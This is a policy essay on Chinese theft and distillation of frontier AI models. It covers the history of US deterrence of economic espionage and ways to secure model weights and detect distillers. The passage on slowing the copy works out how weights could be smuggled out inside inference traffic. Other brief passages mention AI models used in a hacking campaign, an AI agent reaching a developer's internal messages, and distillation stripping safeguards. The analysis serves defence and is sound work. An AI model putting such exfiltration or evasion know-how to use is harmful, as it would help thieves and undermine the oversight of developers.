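In a commentary on cyber deterrence, Nye wrote that its success depends on who is being deterred and from what. He thought major states might be easier to deter from using force than non-state groups from lesser acts. AI theft is a lesser act, but the Chinese developers accused of it lack the anonymity that makes such groups hard to deter. They have headquarters, well-known founders and branded products, and many want foreign customers and investors. Intelligence services need none of these, and their officers rarely keep money in American banks.

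A penalty on a company works best if the company itself decided to steal. If Beijing ordered the theft, the state could compensate the company and continue the theft. The House Select Committee on China calls the distillation campaigns "state-adjacent" and strategically directed, but there is little public evidence of state direction. If officials merely tolerate the campaigns, penalties could give managers a reason to stop and Beijing a reason to restrain companies whose foreign business it wants to protect.

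The threatened penalty would still have to outweigh what the company gains. Losing American business may matter little to a developer that sells mainly in China and already trains on smuggled or domestic chips. A company that hopes to sell to Europe or list its shares abroad has more to lose. This suggests that deterrence will work better on companies with ambitions abroad than on those that American restrictions have already cut off.

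### What is a lead worth?

Even if theft is cheap and penalties are weak, the danger to the United States depends on how valuable its lead is and how much of it theft removes. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Congress that AI will transform every industry and battlefield, and that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will likely win (Alperovitch 2026). By contrast, an opinion article in CyberScoop argues that broad export controls and tariffs have produced only about a one-year edge while accelerating Chinese chip production and straining alliances.

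The two views differ partly over whether either side can win the competition permanently. If an AI system could soon improve itself much faster than people can, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and losing it to a thief could be disastrous. Otherwise, a lead gives its holder some months of better products and weapons, and loses value as others catch up. Heiding and Inglis assume a permanent win is possible when they write of a last chance before "the winner of the AI race is crowned". Nobody has shown that it is, but the possibility is serious enough to justify strong protection for models that might do AI research themselves.

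Estimates also differ on how much theft shortens the US lead. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* suggests that without distillation the lead might be far larger than seven months. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, considers the effect unclear, because another model's answers can interact badly with a company's existing training data and do not always improve the result. A major economic conflict would be hard to justify if stopping distillation lengthened the lead from seven months to nine, but the case would be much stronger if the lead grew to eighteen. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports an observation by Xiao Qian, of the Centre for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, that Washington increasingly links China's AI rise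 to such conduct and treats the competition as a security matter, "whether fully substantiated or not".

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of why even a short lead matters. In June 2026 officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, Axios reported. A developer that is months ahead can let defenders use its model to find and repair weaknesses before hostile hackers have an equally good one.

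But Lohn warns that this advantage can backfire. Attackers can study a repair to work out what flaw it fixes, then attack organisations that have not installed it. AI speeds up that process, so an American lead in finding flaws could give rivals many new ways to break in. Guarding the models too closely also does harm. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that recent restrictions on advanced models are harming American cybersecurity. The lead helps only if defenders get access to the models and install repairs quickly.

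### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people who worry about dangerous AI also want to protect the American lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that securing model weights was critical for preventing AI catastrophes, apart from any concern about national competition. Amodei later argued that developers can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. This connects the two aims, because a rival that steals the weights immediately removes that margin.

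Theft can also be dangerous in itself, whether or not American companies would ever slow down. Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors strip out a model's security protocols, and Khawam cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep much of the original's ability but fewer of its restraints. If the developer of a distilled model publishes its weights, anyone can use it.

The objection is that guarding a lead can speed up the race. A government that treats a model as a strategic asset will be reluctant to let its developer pause. A rival that cannot buy or copy the technology has more reason to build its own, as China's push for domestic chips suggests. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to check a model. Neither country can easily see whether the other is being careful, so each may assume the worst and go faster.

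An unprotected lead also creates pressure to deploy quickly. A developer that expects thieves to copy its model within months has a strong reason to use it soon, and longer testing gives the thieves more time to steal it. Better security removes that pressure and is necessary for any deliberate slowdown, so the safety argument holds for model weights.

The argument is much less convincing as a reason to pursue the largest possible lead, because a lead provides time for safety work only if its holder agrees to use it that way. So far American politicians have mostly cited the lead as a reason to keep going. The argument would be more credible if developers or the government said in advance how many months of the lead they would give up, and for which tests.

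## Did earlier attempts to deter Chinese economic espionage work?

American pressure probably reduced Chinese hacking of companies for a few years. Break-ins that the security firm FireEye traced to China fell steeply from mid-2014, soon after Washington charged five Chinese military officers. The number stayed low after Barack Obama threatened sanctions and then, in September 2015, agreed with Xi Jinping to forbid commercial theft. Changes inside China's armed forces probably contributed to the decline. By 2018, American officials said the theft had resumed. Nobody has measured an effect on theft from any of the later attempts. One of them, the Justice Department's China Initiative, harmed scientists even though prosecutors never showed that they had stolen anything.

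### How much did theft cost the victims?

More than twenty years ago, Chinese hackers targeted the US government and its defence contractors in a campaign known as Titan Rain. In 2009, Operation Aurora hit large American technology companies. By then Nortel, once Canada's largest technology company, had gone bankrupt. Heiding and Inglis write that Chinese hackers took its patents and know-how in 2004 and that Huawei filled the gap Nortel left.

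The theft may have helped competitors and hastened Nortel's collapse, but the company was already weak enough that it could easily have failed anyway. It had lost most of its market value when the telecoms boom ended in the early 2000s, and in 2004 it sacked its chief executive over an accounting scandal.

The link is much clearer for American Superconductor, whose software controlled wind turbines. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, stole that software and no longer needed the supplier. American Superconductor lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value and cut hundreds of jobs, while Sinovel went on to sell turbines in the United States that contained the stolen software. Some of the damage came from Sinovel's refusal to take or pay for goods it had ordered, which hurt so much because American Superconductor depended on a single buyer. An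 American jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, about seven years after the theft.

Heiding and Inglis cite a catalogue of more than 300 incidents by researchers at Harvard and Berkeley. It is very probably the one behind Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026), since the two economists work at those universities, cover the same years (1995 to 2024) and thank Heiding for his help. They found only 164 attempts, 129 of them linked to China, so the figure of 300 may come from a broader version. Of the 164 attempts, 38 failed. If this is the right catalogue, those failures contradict the essay's claim that the United States failed to protect its technology every time.

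Kao and Tadepalli searched court records for cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and read roughly 3,000 Justice Department web pages. They added cases from news reports, security companies and other people's lists, then checked each one by hand. They left out cases where companies handed over technology as a condition of doing business in China, and breaches that exposed only customer data.

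The total depends on which cases a list includes. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Its list covers covert influence operations and spying by Chinese intelligence officers but excludes more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits. All such lists omit thefts that nobody detected or reported.

The economists' data are more informative about damage. They compared targeted companies with others in the same industry and found that a successful theft left revenue about 40% lower within five years. Failed attempts had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that the targets were declining anyway. The drop could still have other causes, because a company with poor security may be badly run in other ways, as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge. Thefts that ruin their victims are probably also more likely to reach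 court and enter the data.

The losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that in faster-moving industries a stolen technology would soon have been obsolete anyway. AI is one of the fastest-moving industries, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what an AI developer would lose. The estimate for whole industries is even less reliable. Kao and Tadepalli put the ten-year fall in American exports from targeted sectors at 60% in December 2025 and at 40% three months later.

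### The 2014 indictments

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report that traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The victims included the aluminium maker Alcoa, the nuclear company Westinghouse and subsidiaries of the German solar manufacturer SolarWorld, according to EuRepoC's *APT1* (2022). The report made it easier for Washington to confront Beijing in public. But within months, Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying gave Beijing an effective reply.

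In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit, the first American charges against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking. That August it also charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman accused of organising the theft of plans for American military aircraft. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016, but the five officers stayed in China and have never stood trial.

Prosecutors had therefore imposed very little on the officers themselves, yet hacking declined soon afterwards. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups believed to be based in China or working in its interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them in the United States. The number of active break-ins began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the Obama-Xi agreement. By June 2016 it had fallen 90% in two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic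 Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

These are the best published numbers, but they come only from FireEye's customers and investigations, so they omit break-ins that its products and staff could not detect.

### The threat of sanctions and the 2015 agreement

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By the end of August, newspapers reported that officials had begun to prepare sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi's state visit in September, Obama told American business leaders that the planned measures would put "significant strains" on relations if China did not resolve the problem.

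On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also promised to help with each other's computer crime investigations and to set up regular high-level talks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* judged that the leaked threat "seemed to have worked".

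The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) points out that the agreement exempted a wide range of espionage, because Washington wanted its own agencies to remain free to spy. A government could still steal a jet engine design for its air force, but it could not give that design to an aircraft manufacturer.

FireEye saw a further drop in the months before Xi's visit and suggested that someone may have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. If so, Beijing could restrain at least some of these groups when it had a reason to. That would matter for AI, where one of the main unknowns is how much control the state has over those who steal the technology.

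The break-ins didn't stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups enter company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them out. Three groups entered the networks of four companies involved in making semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye saw no data leave. Navigation software is useful to both navies and shipping companies, so an outsider who can't see where the files end up can't tell whether taking them broke the agreement.

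### Why did the intrusions fall?

John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security work at the time, credited the combination of charges, sanctions and diplomacy, which he called a giant "No trespassing" sign, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, mentioned embarrassment over the 2013 report as well as the indictment, among several factors. Both men had a stake in these explanations, but the dates allow a rough check on them and on competing ones.

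| Explanation | Date | Fit with a fall that began in mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of Unit 61398 | February 2013 | Weak on its own, since more than a year passed first |
| Xi's anti-corruption campaign | From January 2013 | Possible, if officers had been hacking for private gain |
| Indictment of five officers | May 2014 | Good |
| Threat of sanctions and the agreement | April to September 2015 | Too late to start the fall, but may have deepened it |
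| Reorganisation of the military's hacking units | December 2015 | Too late to start the fall, but may have prolonged it |
| Better concealment | Gradual | Possible, since well-hidden break-ins escape the count |

The indictment best fits the timing of the decline, though a single coincidence in time is weak evidence. FireEye reports the decline for the United States and 25 other countries combined. Separate figures would help a great deal to distinguish between these explanations, because American threats should have reduced break-ins mostly in the United States, while reforms in China should have reduced them everywhere.

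Some of the hacking had probably moved to other agencies. In June 2016 David Sanger of the *New York Times*, quoted by China Digital Times (2016), reported that American intelligence officials thought the Chinese army was stealing less for state-owned companies. They said that much of the work had shifted to the intelligence agencies, which could claim to be after national security secrets. These agencies were also harder to catch. CNAS (2018) found few intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement, but expected more capable hackers to keep pursuing China's priority targets.

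MIT Technology Review also reports a more radical theory, that purely commercial theft was never a priority for China's central government. In that case, Xi gave up something he did not value much. This would explain why modest threats seemed to achieve so much, but it would also suggest that similar threats are less likely to deter theft of AI, which Beijing values highly.

The fall was too large and too widely accepted to dismiss. US pressure probably explains part of it, but nobody can say how much, and FireEye itself described the agreement as one point in a longer series of changes.

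### How the theft came back

The Trump administration renewed the agreement, but the restraint did not last. In spring 2018, Fox Business' *China hackers ramp up attacks against US companies, widening trade rift* reported that attacks on American firms were increasing after years of decline. According to Asia Times, the US Trade Representative had just concluded that China was still breaking into American companies for commercial information, as had been its policy for more than a decade. In November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018).

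The Trade Representative's findings were the legal basis for tariffs on China, so the office had a motive to find violations. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* noted that the office's report gave no specifics about the incidents. But private companies saw similar activity. Softpedia's *Chinese failed to fix unfair practices behind trade conflict* cites the security firm Carbon Black, which recorded a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers in the third quarter of 2018.

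The tariffs may have removed a reason for restraint. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by limiting its hacking, but in 2018 it faced tariffs over a long list of grievances, and ending the hacking alone would not have lifted them. *Blocking exports and raising tariffs is a bad defense against cyber espionage* (American University, 2025) offers a broader explanation. It describes research suggesting that states hack their rivals more than the countries they depend on, so cutting trade fails to reduce theft and may increase it. On that view, the agreement held only while relations were fairly calm.

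In 2018 Washington returned to indictments, charging hackers from the group APT10. The group had broken into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies and taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, according to Heritage Foundation's *Why China’s Intellectual Property Theft Is a Concern for National Security*. This time Britain, Australia and New Zealand joined in blaming the Chinese state, as ASPI's *Repository of Cases* records, and China denied any involvement. No one has shown that Chinese hacking then fell as it did in 2014. In 2023, Recorded Future's *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* described Chinese state hacking as more mature, better coordinated and stealthier than before.

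### The China Initiative

In 2018 the Justice Department also began to focus on people inside the United States through the China Initiative, its first programme to direct national security resources explicitly at one country. One of the initiative's main concerns was the Thousand Talents Program, through which China had recruited more than 7,000 scientists and entrepreneurs by that year. Most forms of research collaboration are legal, but some recruits had passed on trade secrets.

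Prosecutors had brought more than 70 cases by 2021, according to Kao and Tadepalli. Many did not allege theft. It is hard to prove that someone stole a secret for a foreign government, so prosecutors also charged academics with grant fraud or with failing to disclose Chinese funding and posts. Such charges can succeed without evidence that technology was transferred, so a conviction may not have prevented a theft.

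Several prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative a month later and replaced it with a strategy that did not focus on a single country.

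In one count by journalists, 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. That proportion alone does not prove bias, since Beijing often recruits people with ties to China. But according to Business Standard, a study of 136 earlier espionage cases found that prosecutors charged Chinese and other Asian Americans disproportionately, and that these defendants were significantly more likely to be innocent than other defendants. The judge in the Linwei Ding case voiced a similar doubt.

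The initiative may also have driven away people American laboratories need. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, covered in Small Wars Journal's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China blamed it for a "brain drain". He noted that 38% of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin. Lohn also thinks American policies that repelled foreign talent helped China's recruiters. The effect on leading AI researchers looks limited so far, since most of those Zilan Qian cites have stayed. But Qian's figure leaves out students who never came and scientists in other fields.

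Nobody has shown that the initiative reduced theft. Its clearest effect on Beijing was to make it stop publishing information about Thousand Talents recruits and rename parts of the programme. Tromblay (2025), who considers insiders the most damaging source of Chinese espionage, writes in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* that recruitment continued under new "foreign expert" schemes. The scrutiny made recruitment harder to see without ending it, much as exposure had done with hacking.

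### Sanctions on hacking contractors

China's intelligence agencies now hire private companies for much of their hacking, and the US has sanctioned some of them. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group over a hacking campaign called Flax Typhoon. Later that month it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, which it accused of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign that had penetrated at least nine American telecommunications companies.

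These penalties came fairly quickly by past standards, but they are a weak test of deterrence. A contractor that works for Chinese security agencies may have no American customers or bank accounts to lose, and the agencies can hire someone else. Salt Typhoon was also mainly a spying operation of a kind the 2015 agreement did not prohibit, so even if penalties had stopped it completely, that would be little evidence that they deter commercial theft.

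No one has published a count comparing intrusions before and after January 2025, as FireEye did for 2014. Hacking did continue. A Chinese campaign that used Anthropic's models, which came to light in 2025, targeted about 30 companies, agencies and institutions, according to Heiding and Inglis. Lohn told Congress's US-China commission in April 2026 that he now heard less optimism about Chinese restraint than there had been at the time of the Obama-Xi meeting.

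### Which threats changed behaviour?

The 2015 threat had several features that the other attempts lacked. It targeted companies and individuals who profited from stolen secrets, and many such companies had foreign business to protect. It had a deadline because Xi wanted a successful state visit. China could also avoid the penalty by making a promise that required it to give up little. Indictments of hackers who never leave China have none of these features, although the 2014 charges may have worked partly because they were new and made later threats more believable.

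Chinese AI developers with ambitions abroad are open to the same kind of pressure. But if Beijing sees AI as central to its economic plans, asking it to restrain these developers would require a much bigger concession than it made in 2015.

American penalties have usually been slow. Sinovel's conviction took about seven years, and Washington charged members of Unit 61398 more than a year after Mandiant had exposed them. Wind turbine controllers and aircraft designs stay valuable for that long, but frontier AI models do not. Even a two-year delay would mean that the penalty came after the thief had gained most of the benefit from the stolen capability. The threat of sanctions, by contrast, led to an agreement within weeks of becoming public.

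Any restraint Washington gained from the 2015 agreement lasted two or three years at most. The agreement set no penalty for violations, and its wording made them hard to prove. Outsiders could judge compliance only because a private company happened to publish its records. Distillation is easier to monitor because American developers can count suspicious exchanges on their own systems every month and see whether a threat reduces them. They would still have to watch for operators who had merely moved to resellers or learned to hide their activity, as some of the hackers probably did after 2014.

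## How far can better security stop the theft?

Good security can stop criminals and most insiders who act alone, but it probably cannot yet stop a leading intelligence service that makes stealing a particular model a top priority. Google and Anthropic do not promise that level of protection in their security policies, and the group drafting the strictest standard wants developers to be able to meet it by 2028 or 2029. Developers can also make distillation slower and less rewarding, though some of their defences may harm honest customers. These defences work before the thief has gained anything, whereas past prosecutions often came years after the theft.

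### Five levels of security

In 2024 RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies, and used their advice to define five security levels (SL) for model weights. Each level corresponds to the attackers a system should keep out, and includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should keep out | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
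| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
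| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

SL4 covers operations that the leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the few they care about most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge.

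RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It said that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer can cut a research system off from the internet, but customers have to reach a commercial model online. RAND therefore recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and allow only a few operations on them.

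The levels rest on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder those states.

### Where do the leading developers stand?

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, it recommends "Security level 2+", which is SL2 with extra defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. Google says the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together.

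SL2+ seems low for a model that is good at hacking, because Lohn thinks China has a growing reason to steal such models. Google concedes that states might want such a model, but argues that automated defences could limit the damage and that stricter security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It adds that its actual security may often exceed these minimums.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 covered criminals, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That assessment faulted the company for indicating only vaguely how much security it required. In May 2025 Anthropic had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page. The standard therefore left out targeted attacks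 and recruited employees, two of the most likely ways for an intelligence service to steal a model.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic also cited RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's security must now cover insiders, and that the company's recommendations for the industry name security level 4 (SL4) and include guarding even against its own chief executives. Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires this, Anthropic should be trying to do it whether or not anyone else does.

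Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the SL5 standard, estimated in a talk on data centre *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. The estimate is informal, and Thiergart stressed that companies do not publish this information, but known incidents are consistent with it. Google failed for more than a year to stop Linwei Ding, an insider of the kind SL3 is meant to catch, and an outside team's AI agent reportedly reached Anthropic's internal messages in less than 12 hours, but not its model weights.

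### Approvals and staff vetting

A developer can require several people to approve access to the weights, so that neither a dishonest employee nor a hacker with a stolen password can reach them alone. Heiding and Inglis report that Anthropic does this for its most sensitive weights, with each approver holding a separate key or credential, and that the system is expensive to run. In October 2024, Anthropic also published plans to make access temporary, require a stated reason for it, and plant fake weights to expose intruders who touched them.

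Some of RAND's experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to a model, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Developers can ease this conflict by giving researchers tools that run experiments on a model without letting them copy it.

Approvals fail if a foreign intelligence service recruits enough of the approvers, so developers also need to vet their staff. The SL5 standard sorts staff into five tiers. Those in the lowest tier get basic background checks, while those in the highest get interviews with them and their references, close monitoring, and restrictions that continue after they leave. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they must work in pairs.

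Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop theft by a state. They ask whether the government should help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Vetting could also repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative if companies treated Chinese origin as a sign of disloyalty.

### Slowing the copy

Model weights are large, so a limit on how fast data can leave a protected system can delay a thief for a long time. An intruder could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware allowed only 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy would take about 230 days, which would give defenders many chances to notice.

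A model that serves customers needs more outgoing bandwidth. If it produces a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, it sends out about 4 megabytes of text every second. An intruder who controlled the machines and hid stolen data in a tenth of that stream could copy the weights in about two months.

Defenders can check for this by rerunning a sample of the model's answers on a trusted machine and comparing the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes this check to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. If the checks limited hidden data to a thousandth of the stream, the theft in the example would take almost 16 years. A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights, which would somewhat reduce the stolen model's quality.

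RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful. The arithmetic supports the first view for machines that store model weights but don't serve customers. For a popular product, most of the benefit depends on how well the checks work.

### Protected chips and isolated research

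Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing isolates this work inside protected hardware, so someone who controls the rest of the computer still cannot read the data. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), this makes response times roughly 10% to 20% longer, and most deployed models run without it.

Even with confidential computing, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. An attacker with physical access might read them there. Thiergart and colleagues also find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. Chipmakers take years to develop stronger protections, so AI developers who want them by 2028 have to press for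 them now.

CloakLM is a partial remedy that needs no new hardware. It scatters a model's weights around the chip's memory, so an attacker who copies the raw contents gets scrambled weights. The model still runs at nearly its normal speed. CloakLM does not protect against an attacker who controls the software that runs the model, and Jain and colleagues present it as a way to make theft harder.

The SL5 standard goes much further and isolates the whole research network from the internet. Within that network, the weights sit in more restricted enclaves, which run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, at least with current methods. Researchers also need data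 from outside. Staff would have to hold it in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks, but nobody can yet detect sophisticated ones reliably.

Isolating weights does less to protect algorithmic secrets, for which a later RAND study defines five matching levels.

There are few public figures for how much money or research time all this would take. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The delay suggests that a leading company will give up weeks of progress when it considers the danger serious enough, though it does not show how much money or time protecting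 weights would require.

### What remains unsolved

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society which problems mattered most. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first, better sharing of threat information second, confidential computing fourth, methods for auditing AI companies' security seventh, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The module is much like the device RAND asked for in 2024, so one of the main obstacles to SL5 remained two years later.

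Some of these researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. Still, the case for audits is good. Defences discourage only thieves who know about them, but a developer that describes its defences in detail helps thieves get around them. An independent auditor could confirm that a developer had reached SL3 or SL4 without revealing how.

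### Finding distillers among the customers

None of these protections stops distillation, because a distiller only needs the model's answers. Developers have to recognise distillers among millions of paying customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in the security agencies' September advisory. They include accounts that run day and night, reach their maximum usage almost as soon as they open, act in coordination, suddenly change their identifying details, or handle as much traffic on a single subscription as a large company would.

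The agencies also want companies to check customers' identities more thoroughly. This makes running thousands of accounts more expensive, but a reseller can buy verified identities or use those of real customers. The checks also take some privacy from honest customers and may shut out people without the right documents.

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people when distillers are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and distillers control 20,000 of them. A detector that catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 19,000 distiller accounts and 99,800 honest ones, so about 84% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged only one honest account in 10,000, that share would fall to about 5%. Companies can therefore use a weak signal to decide which accounts to examine, but they need much stronger evidence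 before they punish anyone.

### Spoiling what distillers collect

Hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning gives only partial protection, because distillers have found ways to recover some of it. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI recommends a more aggressive defense, in which companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation so that the collected data is less useful. A company might give the correct answer with a different line of reasoning, shorten the reasoning, or vary the style. It might also quietly send a suspect's requests to a weaker model. Another option, differential privacy, adds controlled random noise to the answers, but more noise makes them less accurate for everyone who receives them.

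The advisory is not entirely consistent about how sure a company should be that a request is malicious before degrading its answers. Its summary refers to suspected attempts, whereas Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the advice applies to requests that a company is highly confident are malicious. The difference matters because a wrongly flagged programmer may unknowingly build on worse answers, while a blocked customer could complain or go elsewhere.

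Secretly altered answers can also reach people who have never dealt with the American company. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so those customers would have received altered answers. Such answers could also distort research on a model's safety. The agencies therefore say that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, which works only if the companies know which accounts belong to those researchers and evaluators.

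The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. A wrong answer to a maths problem is easy to find and discard, so altering answers would probably work best where they are hard to check, as with reasoning and judgement. Even then, distillers can compare answers from several accounts or several American models.

Altering answers makes most sense as a last resort, against accounts that a company has good evidence against. The changes work best if they remove useful reasoning but leave the answer correct. When the evidence is weaker, usage limits and identity checks do less harm because customers can see and contest them.

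### Why rivals hesitate to share warnings

If the companies that a distiller uses compared suspicious network addresses, payment details and timing, each could see the whole campaign instead of only its own part. A distiller banned by one company would also find it harder to start again at another.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, they were still sharing only limited information about distillation in April 2026 because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The law restricts some exchanges between competitors because companies can use them to fix prices or divide up customers. Exchanging narrow security information would probably be legal, since courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against its harm to competition. But courts decide case by case, so cautious company lawyers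 may prefer to share less.

The US has solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress put that position into law the following year. Joe Khawam's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation and other AI security risks. Congress could then make that statement permanent.

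Apart from the antitrust risk, if companies shared lists of suspects without checking them, one company's mistake could shut an honest customer out of every leading American model. A sensible antitrust exemption would cover technical evidence of fraud but not prices, business plans or the content of ordinary customers' conversations.

The government can also share what it knows, though a Lawfare commentary found the commitments in the White House's April memorandum underwhelming. The proposed Model Theft Act would give developers a voluntary, confidential channel for reporting distillation to the government.

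### Voluntary or mandatory standards?

Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in Congress on 22 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, to work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. A separate group of AI companies and operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services would develop standards for using AI in defence.

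The bill would give NIST 180 days after enactment to begin talking to companies. NIST would have a year to publish the distillation standards after developing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them. The bill is before the House science committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Heiding and Inglis want binding rules instead. They propose a single set of minimum controls on how frontier developers store weights, run training and manage insiders, and compare these to the rules for nuclear security and financial markets. They would also designate AI as critical infrastructure so CISA could set and enforce basic requirements. To offset the cost, they suggest reducing regulatory liability for companies that require several people to approve access to weights, and making such controls a condition of federal contracts.

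In their policies, Google and Anthropic both say that some protections are worthwhile only if everyone adopts them, which unintentionally supports the case for binding rules. The claim is partly true, because a thief who wants a frontier model can steal from whichever leading developer has the worst security. A company that is alone in paying for SL4 also loses time to its rivals. A rule that binds every frontier developer would reduce both problems, which voluntary standards leave in place.

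The case for voluntary standards is that regulators could easily require the wrong things. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. Threats also change quickly, and CISA, which has lost staff to layoffs, would have to enforce the rules.

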